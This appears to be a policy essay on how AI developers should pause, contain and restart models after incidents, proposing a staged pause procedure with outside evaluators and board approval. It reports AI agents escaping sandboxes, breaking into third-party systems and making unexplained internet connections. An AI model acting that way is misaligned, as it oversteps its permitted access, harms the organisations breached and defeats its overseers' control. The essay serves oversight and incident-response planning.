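*Deployment Corrections* (Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, 2023) is an early plan for this work. It adapts the way security teams handle break-ins, from preparation to recovery. It proposes that developers have options between doing nothing and a full shutdown, such as blocking some users, limiting how often people can use a model or removing one feature.

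Companies have since used most of these options. OpenAI restricts advanced cyber work to vetted users, and Anthropic passes flagged requests to a weaker model. The paper also advised developers to keep control over access to their models. Moonshot gave up that control when it published its model's weights.

**To carry out a pause, a company needs a list of every place the model runs.** In July, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of the research model behind the break-in. The list should include models derived from the original, copies at cloud providers, and tests run by partners, such as those that led to Anthropic's breaches. It should also name someone who can stop each copy at any hour.

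Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it could not separate customers by nationality. A developer can prepare controls that cut off access by user, country, feature or tool while leaving other uses running, and practise using them. If it can, within minutes, remove a model's ability to run code, it may not need to withdraw the whole model.

Staff need to know what evidence justifies a pause before a project leader objects to one. A company might decide to stop a job after one unexplained connection from its sandbox to the internet, and to stop all jobs of that type if it happens in two of them. Ending a pause should require more evidence than starting one.

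A developer needs a plan for customers who rely on a model it may pause. For example, a hospital that uses the model to sort appointment requests needs to know which model will replace it and whether the hospital must test the replacement first. Contracts can state that the developer may withdraw a model without advance notice for safety reasons, what refund it owes and how it will tell customers. Without such terms, the fear of breaching contracts gives the developer another reason not to pause.

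Staff who object to a company's decisions need a protected way to report their concerns. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer also helped make the decisions staff might object to, and in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Staff should therefore also be able to report to directors who do not run the company.

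California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule is far too slow for a model that is about to go on sale. Staff objections can work when they are raised in time, as in September, when OpenAI decided to drop GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

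California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither deadline would apply to a worrying test result with no incident, like Astra's in August, though OpenAI told the US government about that result voluntarily.

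A company whose model has broken into somebody's systems should act faster than these laws require. Anthropic took about three days to notify the organisations it had identified. Each day of delay left them with passwords that somebody else might also have obtained.

### Telling rivals

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that the discovery of dangerous capabilities in one company's model should lead to pauses at other companies. Developers would test their models for such capabilities. If a model failed the tests, its developer would pause some work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all study the problem and resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

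The proposal came in four versions. Companies could take part under public pressure alone, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. An agreement between competitors might break antitrust law, a risk noted in the proposal that still worries the companies three years later.

Developers have adopted the parts that each can carry out alone, but not the joint pause. They test for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some work and strengthened their safeguards. The closest precedent for a joint pause is Anthropic's halt to its own cyber evaluations after the Hugging Face break-in, but Anthropic learned of the problem from a public announcement and decided for itself what to stop.

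A shared warning system would be easier to arrange than a joint pause because developers would not have to discuss their launch dates. For example, OpenAI could tell other developers that its agents had escaped through a package server, and those developers could check their own servers the same day.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outsiders permanent access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the outsiders' main tasks as checking whether the company follows its stated practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess the alignment of models and training methods. OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

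Johnson reported that by the end of November Anthropic had embedded METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* says Accenture's staff can follow a model during training, trace decisions about its use and speak directly to employees. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said the exact details were "still being worked out".

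METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team that size cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who had been sceptical of the companies in August, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

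Krell's objection applies more to general oversight than to a pause. Six people may not be able to follow everything Anthropic does, but they could check whether one repaired sandbox holds before a training run resumes. They would need to see the original fault, the repair and the test results, and have enough time to attack the repair themselves.

Evaluators get less access than the companies promised partly because the companies want to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi. Security is another argument for limiting access, since an outside group with access to several developers would be an attractive target. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and they later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

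A separate METR investigation shows that investigators may see information that is not published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers and reached its own conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies speed up.

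METR had better terms in an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. A company could offer similar terms to whoever checks its exit condition.

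Even a well-informed evaluator has no power to order a pause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after METR's November investigation that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic does not have to agree with her, whereas a bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can issue orders.

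Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it earns money when companies release models. Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could pay for many more evaluators, but Accenture's stake in the partnership may make it hesitate to recommend a long pause. Anthropic's plan to use several evaluators reduces this risk if each can publish its disagreements.

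### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

- **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
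- **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor checks the same controls independently.
- **An independent board committee.** The committee receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training, so a company that follows the accord has to look for behaviour like July's before release. Reports to the committee from insiders and outsiders also make it harder for an executive to hide a problem from the board.

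But none of these duties includes ordering a pause. A committee could let a company keep training while it fixes the fault. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

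### When the person who decides also answers for revenue

At OpenAI, the person who can accept a model's remaining risk is also the one investors blame for a missed launch. Anthropic's chief executive has had public shareholders since November. Because a prevented break-in leaves no record, investors see only the cost of a pause, in the next quarter's results.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks companies can handle the decision to pause. ITPro quotes him as saying that a company should not release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. The advice is sensible, but people's confidence in a product's safety may depend on how much they would lose by delaying its release.

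People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about how much such pressure affects it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for California's law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of Mythos. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, but he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

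A pause procedure should not depend on the current chief executive being careful, because the next one may be less so. The simplest protection is to separate the right to pause deployment from the right to resume it. Many people, including an on-call engineer, should be able to order a small, short pause. Only a body that gains nothing from the launch should be able to approve a restart after a serious incident.

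The members of an independent committee may meet rarely, know less than the staff and depend on management for information. They could also become too cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product. Embedded evaluators could give the committee its own source of information, and requiring it to publish the reasons for its decisions would expose excessive caution as well as haste.

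### A specimen procedure

The procedure below is for a model with offensive cyber capability that may have acted without authorisation. The deadlines are suggestions, except the two 30-minute periods, which follow OpenAI's August rule. "Documented" means a company has described doing something very similar, and "partial" means an important part is new.

| Step and deadline | Who acts | What happens if nobody decides | What must be shown to move on | Precedent |
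|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the alert, within 30 minutes | Monitoring system pages on-call safety, security and research staff | The system pages their managers | A named person has taken charge | Documented: OpenAI |
| 2. Stop the job, within 30 more minutes | Any one of the on-call staff | Software stops the job | The job has stopped, or staff have recorded why the alert was false | Partial: OpenAI expects staff to pause, but the stop is not automatic |
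| 3. Contain the damage, within 1 hour of the stop | Head of security | The job's network access and passwords stay blocked | Nothing the model started is still running, and the records are safe | Partial: OpenAI cut network access and locked away weights in July |
| 4. Set the scope, within 24 hours | Head of safety | All jobs with the same model and type of access stop | A written list of what has stopped and where | Documented: both companies stopped whole types of work in July |
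| 5. Inform others: victims within 24 hours of identification, other developers within 72, governments by the legal deadline | Heads of security and legal affairs | The notice goes out with the facts known so far | Those affected have enough detail to protect themselves | Partial: both companies told victims; neither has described a routine for warning rivals |
| 6. Review the scope, within 72 hours | Safety group recommends; chief executive may confirm or widen the pause, but only the board committee may narrow it | The pause continues | A written decision with reasons | Partial: OpenAI's safety group advises its leadership; the limit on narrowing is new |
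| 7. Set the exit condition, within 7 days | Safety group drafts; board committee approves | Nothing restarts | A test, a pass mark and an outside checker, chosen before anyone sees the results | Partial: OpenAI listed four requirements in August without pass marks |
| 8. Repair and test, with a review every 14 days | Engineers repair; outside evaluators attack the repair | The pause continues | The cause is understood, the model passes the test and the evaluators give a written opinion | Partial: Anthropic says it may extend its six-week delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January; an outside opinion as a condition is new |
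| 9. Resume in stages | Chief executive proposes; board committee approves | The next stage waits | Each stage runs for a set time without a confirmed breach | Partial: OpenAI used smaller training runs before its largest; the committee's approval is new |
| 10. Publish an account, within 30 days of the restart | Chief executive; outside evaluators may add their own | The board committee publishes one | Outsiders can compare the exit condition with the results | Partial: OpenAI published a technical report, but no pass marks |

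After a worrying test result, the company would start at step 4, since there may be no running job to stop and no victim to inform. In August, OpenAI announced its partial pause of Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical, so 24 hours is a realistic deadline.

The pause continues by default at every step after the first day. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described a similar default in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, saying that staff would be unable to proceed with jobs until those jobs met the new security requirements. A fixed end date would reverse the default, because the company could simply wait for it to pass.

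A pause doesn't have to be long to meet these conditions. The Insider reports that OpenAI cut its models off from the internet after an agent escaped in September, and resumed training on 1 October. That would put the restart 11 days after the escape, although Bloomberg's account suggests that some of the work waited longer. A well-prepared company could complete steps 1 to 8 in 11 days if the fault was simple and the evaluators were already inside the company.

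OpenAI offered a good example of a staged return in July, in a case unrelated to Hugging Face. Employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

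Step 8 would have made the most difference in early July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests after closing only the known routes out of the sandbox. An outside team asked to find a new route would have had a good chance of succeeding, since the agents found one within a day.
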